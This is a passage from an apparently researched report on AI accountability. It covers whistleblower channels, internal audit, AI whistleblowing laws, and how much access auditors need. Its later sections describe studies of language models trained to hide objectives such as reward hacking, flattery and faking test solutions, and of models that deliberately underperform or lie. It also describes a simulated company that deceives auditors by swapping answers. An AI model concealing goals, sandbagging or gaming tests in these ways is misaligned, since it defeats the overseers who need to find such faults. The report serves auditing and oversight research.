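The causes described so far affect people who are free to speak, but contracts can also restrict what staff may say. A confidentiality agreement bars staff from revealing the company's information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if they reveal nothing secret.

In May 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for requiring departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the policy, according to The Information.

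On 4 June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* sets out their argument. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked the companies to drop any agreement that prohibits criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection from retaliation if staff went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

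OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline, leaders' office hours and question sessions with the board. It also defended confidentiality, arguing that leaks about its technology could help malicious actors. The reply addressed part of the complaint, since the contracts did not stop employees from telling a manager. But managers have less reason to act on a concern if they know the employee cannot take it elsewhere.

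Contracts affect audits more directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that employees may worry that talking to an outside reviewer will breach their confidentiality agreements. The company may also have reason to discourage frankness, because a review showing that it knew of a possible harm and did not respond could help prove negligence in court. The paper recommends that managers tell staff exactly what they may share. This would take little effort, and without it even a reviewer with permission to interview staff may get guarded answers.

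Dropping one clause did not resolve the letter's complaint that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) made the same point a year later, noting that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the row over non-disparagement, and was the only major AI company to have done so when campaigners wrote *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. The campaigners had interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies, and reported that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal whistleblowing system. The Information reports that one company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

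### When leaders hear the warning and decline to act

Leaders cannot hear every concern, so part of a manager's job is to decide which ones to pass on. Suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns a year, ten of them serious, and leaders have time to study 50. If managers pass on the ten serious concerns and 40 others, leaders see all the serious ones. If leaders pick 50 at random, they will see 0.5 serious concerns on average. Good filtering therefore helps serious warnings reach leaders, but managers in the interview studies seem to have sorted concerns partly by the speaker's seniority, the effect on a launch and the threat to the business, none of which measures how serious a concern is.

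Leaders may also decide not to act on a warning that gets past the filter, as happened at OpenAI. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and an automated review system flagged the posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). In February 2026 police named the user as the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people.

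Here the system detected the posts, staff spoke up and leaders listened, but staff and leaders disagreed about what the evidence called for. OpenAI said it had banned the account, but that the posts did not meet its standard for telling the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It said it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Those are legitimate concerns, and the decision looks worse now than it could have at the time. To judge the standard fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts staff had flagged and how many of those users went on to hurt anybody. It is also hard to say what a report to the police would have changed, because local officers already knew the suspect and had once temporarily removed guns from the home.

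OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. The province's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026: *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*). Lawsuits reported in September give a different account of the decision. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police, and that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026: *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In both accounts the warning reached people who could act on it, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had escalated the concern would find nothing wrong. To distinguish between the accounts, the auditor would need a record of who made the decision and what reasons they gave.

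## Which arrangements bring warnings to senior leaders?

There are two main ways to get a warning past the managers who might stop it. An internal audit team looks for problems and reports them to the board. A reporting channel relies on staff to raise problems themselves, and requires the company to pass their reports on.

### Internal audit and the board

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an end-to-end framework for internal audits of algorithms. It used "internal audit" in the everyday sense of an audit by a company's own staff. Specialists in corporate governance use the term more narrowly, for a permanent team that checks whether the company's risk management and controls work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this team as independent of top executives and reporting directly to the board,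 usually to its audit committee. The difference matters because an audit in the everyday sense can find a fault in a model and still leave the finding with the manager who ordered it.

The narrower meaning is the one used in the Three Lines Model, a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors that most listed companies use. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product, who are mainly responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance and security, who support and challenge the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of day-to-day operations and tells the board how well the other two lines are managing risk.

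Boards need reports from the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit because outside directors work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the directors want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that report. For example, an executive might report that a test environment is isolated from the internet, and the auditor might add that nobody has checked the logs since it was isolated.

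Schuett thinks frontier developers particularly need an internal audit team. The people who train a model often test it too, and because they want to release it, they may play down a worrying result. An auditor could sit in on their discussion and question their interpretation. Several developers have also promised to pause work if their safeguards fall behind their models' abilities. Because a pause would be very expensive, staff have a strong motive to find the safeguards adequate. An auditor could check their assessment by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

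Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive warnings from staff, although this is not one of its usual jobs. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board, and sensitive information would stay inside the company.

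### What internal auditors could check

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible subjects of an internal audit into three levels: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and incident response), and the company's governance, which includes its escalation routes. Findings about a model go out of date quickly, and auditing a model requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. Governance changes slowly, and auditors already have established methods for examining it. Escalation, the subject that matters most here, is therefore among the easier ones to audit.

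An auditor could test this by drawing a sample of past alerts and tracing each one upwards to find out who heard about it and what they decided. If one serious alert in ten never gets past the team that received it, a random sample of 20 serious alerts would include at least one such alert about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). At OpenAI, a check like this in early July 2026 might have found the June alert about the agents' message board.

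However, the sample can only include recorded alerts, so it misses engineers who kept quiet. Internal audit is therefore better at catching managers who soften or stop a warning than at helping staff who are afraid to give one, unless it also takes reports or interviews people with no alert on file.

Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days, which means about three releases between annual audits. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with quick reviews where something has changed. In their view, an outside firm is more independent, but giving it technical information creates a security risk, so they favour a head of audit on the company's staff who can bring in outside specialists.

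Internal auditors who are formally independent may not stay that way. Schuett warns that top executives often find informal ways to influence their auditors, so he regards outside auditors as a necessary complement. He also expects that researchers will resent auditors who delay their work and that few people will know both auditing and AI. He cites OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because directors felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. A chief executive who can keep information from the board can probably keep it from auditors too, at least for a while.

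The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. But well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors, so these associations do not show how much the auditors contributed. In 2024, he could not identify any frontier developer with an internal audit team from public information, and he postponed research on the effects of these teams until a developer had one.

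The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to create an internal audit department. It requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assessing whether they handle systemic risk adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does this, though, so they can comply without an internal audit department. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole, rather than particular models or security standards.

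### California's reporting channel

California requires some AI developers to let staff report directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected whistleblowers at AI companies since 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal reporting channel.

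1. An employee reports a concern, anonymously if they wish. They must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.
2. The company updates the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
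4. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person.

This design addresses several reasons staff stay silent. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment, and a monthly reply gives staff some evidence that speaking up is worthwhile. The quarterly report carries concerns past any middle managers who would have stopped them. It also gives auditors a record of what the company did about each warning.

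But this channel is too slow for urgent warnings. At OpenAI, about six and a half weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board in May and the attack on Hugging Face. A company that did only what the Act requires could have waited until the attack was over to tell its directors about a report made in May. Staff still need a faster way to escalate urgent problems, such as the severity levels OpenAI has since introduced.

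### Who can use it, and for what

The Act guarantees the channel only to "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophes. A court may have to decide. The Act leaves out contractors, although frontier companies often use them to attack models in search of weaknesses. In January 2026, based on public information, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only developer large enough to be required to give its staff a channel, though that may have changed as other companies trained bigger models.

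The provision also covers a narrow range of risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The staff who wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect could not have relied on this provision, because one user planning a shooting fits none of the three. The team that saw agents exchanging messages in May would have had to guess whether this could lead to harm on that scale.

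Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that these conditions will discourage people with reasonable concerns and make lawsuits long and expensive. She reads the Act as requiring more of whistleblowers than a good-faith belief. She is right about protection against retaliation, which requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. LawAI considers this test fairly generous because the employee does not have to be correct. But it points out that an employee who acts in good faith without reasonable cause may use the channel, yet has no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them.

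Reports of lawbreaking have broader protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or to somebody inside the company with power to investigate. SB 53 makes this protection more useful by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee who sees the company skip a promised test can now report a breach of the law, where previously it might have been only a broken promise. This may matter more than the provision on catastrophic risk, because employees can recognise a skipped test much more easily than a danger that could cause a billion dollars in damage.

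### Contracts and retaliation

SB 53 also forbids developers to use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from taking these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It does not explicitly protect a warning to the public, even when danger is imminent, so it falls short of what the staff who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

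Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the uncertainty itself sends a message to the remaining staff.

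California shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. This would help when both sides have a plausible story, but only if the Act or the general law protected the original complaint. Concerns about child safety would probably not meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

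The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million brings in that much in about ten and a half minutes, so LawAI is surely right that the fine alone will not deter companies. A lawsuit could cost more. Luskin criticizes the Act for not specifying damages or back pay, but LawAI reads existing labour law as entitling a successful whistleblower to damages. Employees can also ask a court to halt the retaliation while the case continues, and the court must consider whether refusing the request would frighten their colleagues.

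### New York, the European Union and Congress

Other lawmakers have taken different approaches, and none of the three below is known to require regular reports to a company's directors.

| Measure | Who can report | Where the warning goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee for breaches of law | The company's channel, then officers and directors; or state and federal authorities | In force since January 2026 |
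| New York's RAISE Act | No whistleblower provisions of its own | Not specified | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the AI provider | The EU's AI Office | Open |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

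Earlier drafts of New York's law protected whistleblowers, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text otherwise closely follows California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The governor signed it in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

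The omission leaves staff in New York less exposed than it might seem. The state's general law on retaliation, set out in Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022), already covers former employees and independent contractors. Paul Hastings explains that a reasonable belief is enough for protection, and that lawmakers relaxed an earlier rule that made employees raise the matter with their employer first. According to LawAI, the law protects reports of a significant danger to even one person. A contractor who tests models is therefore better protected in New York than in California. Protection from retaliation makes it safer to speak, but without a required channel, the contractor's warning may still go no further than their supervisor.

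The EU's tool takes reports directly to the AI Office, bypassing the company. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports, in any EU language, from people who work with providers of general-purpose AI models. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The inbox gives the AI Office a way to contact anonymous reporters, whereas California leaves each company to work out how to send them monthly updates. The AI Office should reply within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission had also announced that, from 2 August 2026, EU law would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. The AI Office began enforcing the Act on that date, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new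 transparency requirements* (2026).

A company's leaders may hear of a concern sent this way only when the regulator contacts them. That is late, but a question from the AI Office is harder to ignore than one from an engineer. An outside route may also make managers take internal warnings more seriously, since an employee who gets no answer can use it.

Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would let workers who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Luskin prefers it to California's SB 53 because it covers contractors and sets no minimum for deaths or dollar damage. It would also void agreements that force disputes into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits. Its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, wants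 it to counter the chilling effect of severance and confidentiality agreements. A letter from 22 groups supported the bill, as his office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

### False alarms, leaks and conflicts of interest

A company might reasonably worry that an open channel will fill up with mistaken or trivial reports. California limits this by restricting who can use the channel, and LawAI accepts that safety staff are likely to send better-informed reports. But the restriction still lets through mistaken reports from safety engineers, and it excludes contractors even when they are right. Sorting the reports after they arrive would be fairer and need not take long. If a company received 60 mistaken reports in a quarter and spent two hours on each, one person could deal with them in three weeks. The greater danger is passing every report to the board because,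 as Schuett describes, directors who receive many uncoordinated reports can suffer from "assurance fatigue".

Leaks are a more serious objection, because a report about a dangerous model may contain information that helps someone misuse it. SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company. It exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Gomez and colleagues propose tiered access, secure rooms and time limits for internal auditors. These precautions seem adequate for most concerns. Employees also have less reason to go to a journalist if they trust a reporting channel inside the company.

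The hardest objection to answer is that the people who run a channel may be the people it receives complaints about. LawAI's examples are an executive who could be the subject of a report, and company lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the whistleblower. California's exception for accused officers helps only a little. It removes the duty to send them the quarterly report, but does not require them to stay out of the investigation or forbid colleagues to tell them about it. The company may also be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people have access to the channel, and the Act does not expressly forbid it to try. Giving the channel to internal auditors who report to the board would help, provided they are independent in practice.

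Public evidence of how people use California's system will be limited at first. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of employee reports, but it will cover only those the office has reviewed. The Act does not require companies to publish how many reports their internal channels receive or how they respond. Even if they did, a low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff had few concerns or that they did not trust the channel. An outside auditor could learn more by comparing the quarterly reports that directors receive with what staff say in confidential interviews.

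## How much does an audit lose when access is limited?

An auditor who needs only a system's outputs can still miss a fault if the company limits the number of queries. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women. The auditor submits *n* applications from each group and compares the shares that the tool selects. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

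where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. With 100 applications per group, this gives 1.96 × √(0.0025 + 0.002475) ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percentage points. The margin falls to about 4.4 points with 1,000 per group and 1.4 points with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many queries.

An auditor limited to 100 queries per group would therefore detect the five-point gap as statistically significant only about 11% of the time. With 1,000 queries per group, the figure rises to about 61%, and reaching 80% takes roughly 1,560. This tool would pass the four-fifths rule, since 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. But a tool that selected 50% of men and 39% of women would fail it, with a ratio of 0.78, and an auditor with 100 queries per group would still miss the 11-point gap more than half the time.

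In practice, public products limit how fast outsiders can query them, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) warns that these limits may prevent statistically significant results. Grey-box access can partly make up for this. Suppose a language model screens applications and has a 45% chance of approving a particular one. An auditor who sees only "yes" or "no" has to submit that application many times to estimate the figure, while an auditor who sees the probability behind the answer needs only one query. Both still need a large sample of applications, because applicants differ.

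### The argument against black-box audits

Random queries measure common behaviour well but often miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, an auditor who asks 1,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With 10,000 questions, the chance is still about 37%. Casper and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 when they argued against relying on black-box access. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

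With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently by calculating gradients, which show how small changes inside the model or to its input would affect the output. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. This test matters most if outsiders will be able to retrain the model or might steal it.

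An auditor can prove that a fault exists by querying a model, but cannot rule one out with any finite number of queries. Casper and colleagues thought that looking inside the model might provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot suspected of telling liberals and conservatives what they want to hear. If a classifier cannot predict the user's stated politics from the model's internal values, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to those politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading those values were imperfect. They also feared that weak audits would do harm by giving the public unjustified confidence.

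Within weeks, a practising auditor replied in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), rejecting all five limitations that Casper and colleagues had listed. One was that black-box tests reveal little about the cause of a fault. The auditor argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether a system is harming people, and that whoever repairs the system should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest.

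For unusual inputs, mathbabe describes using all the available historical data, which shows how a system treated real people. This works well for a hiring tool that has been in use for years, but not for a model that nobody has used yet. Companies also have to supply the data, so this auditor has more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both want information that the public cannot get by sending queries.

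*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that black-box methods work on any type of model. But these methods provide evidence about the actual system only if the company gives the auditor the same system and the same answers that everyone else gets.

### Searching for a hidden fault

To compare levels of access fairly, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about and the auditors don't. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model whose objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way its training scored it, and trained it to conceal that objective. They then asked teams of people who did not know the objective to look for it.

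*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only send queries did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison is also with a team that had both the weights and the training data, so it cannot show how much each helped.

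Trenton Bricken and colleagues then made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues built their own agent and tested it on a much wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Most of the models did not disclose their behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

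With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool had a second AI model write many pieces of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal what it had learned. This counts as a black-box method because the agent saw only outputs. White-box tools did less well. On one group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models trained most robustly against confessing, they lowered it by almost four points.

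One reason is that the agent often failed to use what the white-box tools found. For example, one model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming tests. A tool that reads internal values pointed to concepts from competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have understood the clue. The researchers also planted every behaviour in versions of a single base model, and warn that faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

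The result is therefore weak evidence that auditors can do without white-box access. It also shows that black-box access varies, because a company that offers only a chat window denies the auditor the tool that worked best. Other comparisons have had mixed results. *AuditBench* mentions another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several studies in which detectors that read a model's internal values matched or outperformed monitors that read only its text.

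### Trading access for data or computing power

An auditor who cannot get more access might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by varying access, queries and computing power together. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns one audit task from examples with known answers.

1. Choose an audit task and a way to score the probe's performance.
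2. Give the probe a fixed amount of each resource, for example 100 queries, outputs only and 2,000 adjustable parameters.
3. Train the probe, test it on cases it has not seen, and repeat the whole run 64 times to allow for chance.
4. Do the same for every other combination of resources.
5. Find the combinations that perform equally well. If one has little access but plenty of data and another has the reverse, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

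At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. It then also received the score or probabilities behind that output, and after that the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

#### Measuring a fairness gap

For this task, the probes estimated the gap between two groups' average outcomes in 1,650 small classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by four to ten percentage points. A larger probe cut it by two to ten points, and more access by only one to three.

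This fits the calculation for the hiring tool. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a system's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. On this question, the evidence supports the practising auditor's view over that of Casper and colleagues.

#### Catching a company that swaps answers

Goyal and colleagues then simulated a dishonest company that sometimes answered the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. In the hiring example, the auditor might submit an application that the tool would reject, and the company might return the tool's approval of a similar applicant.

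They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only the final output stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they had, because an approval looks the same whichever application produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the score behind the output added 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added a further 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With all of these, the average was about 0.69, although that includes probes given only one query per model, which learned very little. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

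The simulated company handed over genuine internal values from the substitute input, which did not match the application the auditor had sent. A company that also forged those values would be harder to catch. But a real auditor could compare the company's answers with records of real applicants, or with answers obtained through an ordinary customer's account. The experiment allowed neither comparison, so it shows that outputs from the company are not enough on their own, but not that an auditor always needs access to the hidden layers.

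#### Detecting lies

The lie-detection task used four language models whose weights anyone can download. Each model judged whether simple statements were true or false, and was sometimes instructed to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average AUROC scores for the largest probes, trained on either 100 or 3,000 transcripts. The probes without hidden layers still used a summary of the model's word probabilities, so their scores reflect slightly more than black-box access.

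| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, a probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did better than a probe with no hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues conclude that more data does not, on average, replace access. But this average result depends heavily on Qwen. Across the other three models, the larger dataset averages 0.910 and the single hidden layer averages 0.905, so the two are about equally useful. Adding a hidden layer when the probe already had 3,000 transcripts improved the score on every model, so that result is firmer.

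Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though Mistral gained more than the others did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. This suggests that an auditor negotiating with a company should ask for the hidden layer nearest the output before the rest.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind but only 0.67 on the others. These included denying knowledge of a hazardous subject to a user with harmful intentions, and choosing a wrong answer to mislead such a user. On the wrong answers, AUROC fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as guessing. More training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie,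 which would be absent in a model that lies for another reason.

Even a score of 0.99 could mislead an auditor if lies are rare. A detector with that score might catch 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. An auditor could use it to choose which replies to investigate, but not to prove that any one reply was a lie.

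#### How far the results apply

The classifiers in the fairness and answer-swapping tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and were trained on artificial data. The language models were much larger, but they were not the most capable ones available, and the lies came from a benchmark. The probes were also trained on many examples with known answers, which real auditors seldom have. An auditor examining a new hiring tool, for example, has no equivalent of the 1,155 classifiers with known fairness gaps that were used to train the fairness probes.

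A better method might also achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve under these conditions. The exact trade-offs between access, data and computing power are unlikely to hold elsewhere. The differences between tasks are more useful because they have a plausible explanation. Access to a model's internals helps most when the output leaves out the information the auditor needs.

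### Time and information beyond the model

Goyal and colleagues did not test the effect of limiting documents, training data or the length of the audit, all of which companies also restrict. Charnock and colleagues include them in three proposed levels of access for outsiders who test whether a model has dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the one before. Charnock and colleagues also intended the levels to clarify the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

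| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and control over safety filters | Retraining on the auditor's own data; probabilities behind each word | Full view of internal values; more flexible retraining |
| Other information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, details of safeguards, and the company's statements about its own tests | Detailed descriptions of the company's testing methods; settings used in operation | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data, and safety datasets |
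| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even Level 1 access gives an auditor far more than a public account does. When the public product refuses a request, an auditor may not know whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking it. An auditor with Level 1 access can check by switching off the filter.

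Time determines how much of this access an auditor can use. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat ones that fail. A longer audit takes more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much during the audit that the results no longer apply to the released version.

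Information about the company's own tests can save evaluators some time by showing them what has not been tested. At the lowest level of access, the company may share very little of this information. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full reports, METR could have checked this for itself and might have spotted mistakes in OpenAI's methods.

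Charnock and colleagues believe that the different aspects of access generally cannot replace one another. For example, they say a backdoor would be very hard to find by sending queries, even for an auditor who had the training data. They accept, though, that deeper access or better information can partly make up for a shorter audit. Goyal and colleagues also found that one kind of access could partly replace another in lie detection, but not in the answer-swapping task when the probe saw only outputs. Whether more queries are a fair substitute for access to hidden layers therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for.

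The three levels come from published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts, and nobody has tested whether auditors find more faults with a higher level of access. The levels suit audits for dangerous abilities better than audits for discrimination, where an auditor with Level 1 access and a generous query limit might need little more. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that frontier developers could provide Level 2 access and that existing safeguards could deal with the security risks. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

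### Matching access to the question

An auditor should settle the question before negotiating access. The evidence supports roughly these priorities.

| Audit question | What the auditor needs most |
|---|---|
| Does a tool select one group less often? | Many queries, or complete records of real decisions |
| Why does it do so? | Training data, design documents and the ability to test parts of the system separately |
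| Is the company giving the auditor the system's real answers? | Hidden layers, or an independent source of answers to compare |
| Does a model lie or conceal an objective? | At least one hidden layer, flexible ways to query the model, and examples of several kinds of lie |
| Could somebody draw out a dangerous ability? | Versions without safety training, control over filters, the ability to retrain the model, and at least 20 business days |
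| Did the company follow its own safety process? | Internal test reports, decision records and interviews |

An auditor examining the retailer's hiring tool could waste effort demanding the model's weights when a higher query limit would be more useful. If an auditor is investigating a company's safety process, even unlimited queries to the model would reveal very little.

If an audit with limited access finds discrimination or a dangerous ability, the finding stands, because more access would not make the problem disappear. A clean result is weaker evidence, since there may be problems in parts of the system the auditor could not examine. Casper and colleagues therefore have a strong case for requiring every audit report to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether "no problem found" followed a thorough search or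 a superficial one.

Fixed rules on access are harder to justify because the loss from limited access varies by model. Given only the text of replies, the lie-detection probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A regulator who had studied only Gemma might reasonably decide that text was enough, and auditors of a model like Mistral would then miss many more lies.

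## Why do companies withhold information, and can it be examined safely?

A company may have good reasons to refuse an auditor's request for training data or a model's hidden layers. Some are reasons to restrict who sees the information, and others to restrict what anyone publishes. For instance, a company with a valuable method for preparing training data can reasonably keep it out of a public report and still show it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. NTIA's 2024 report made a similar distinction, suggesting that some information be given to the public and sensitive material be reserved for groups trusted to safeguard it.

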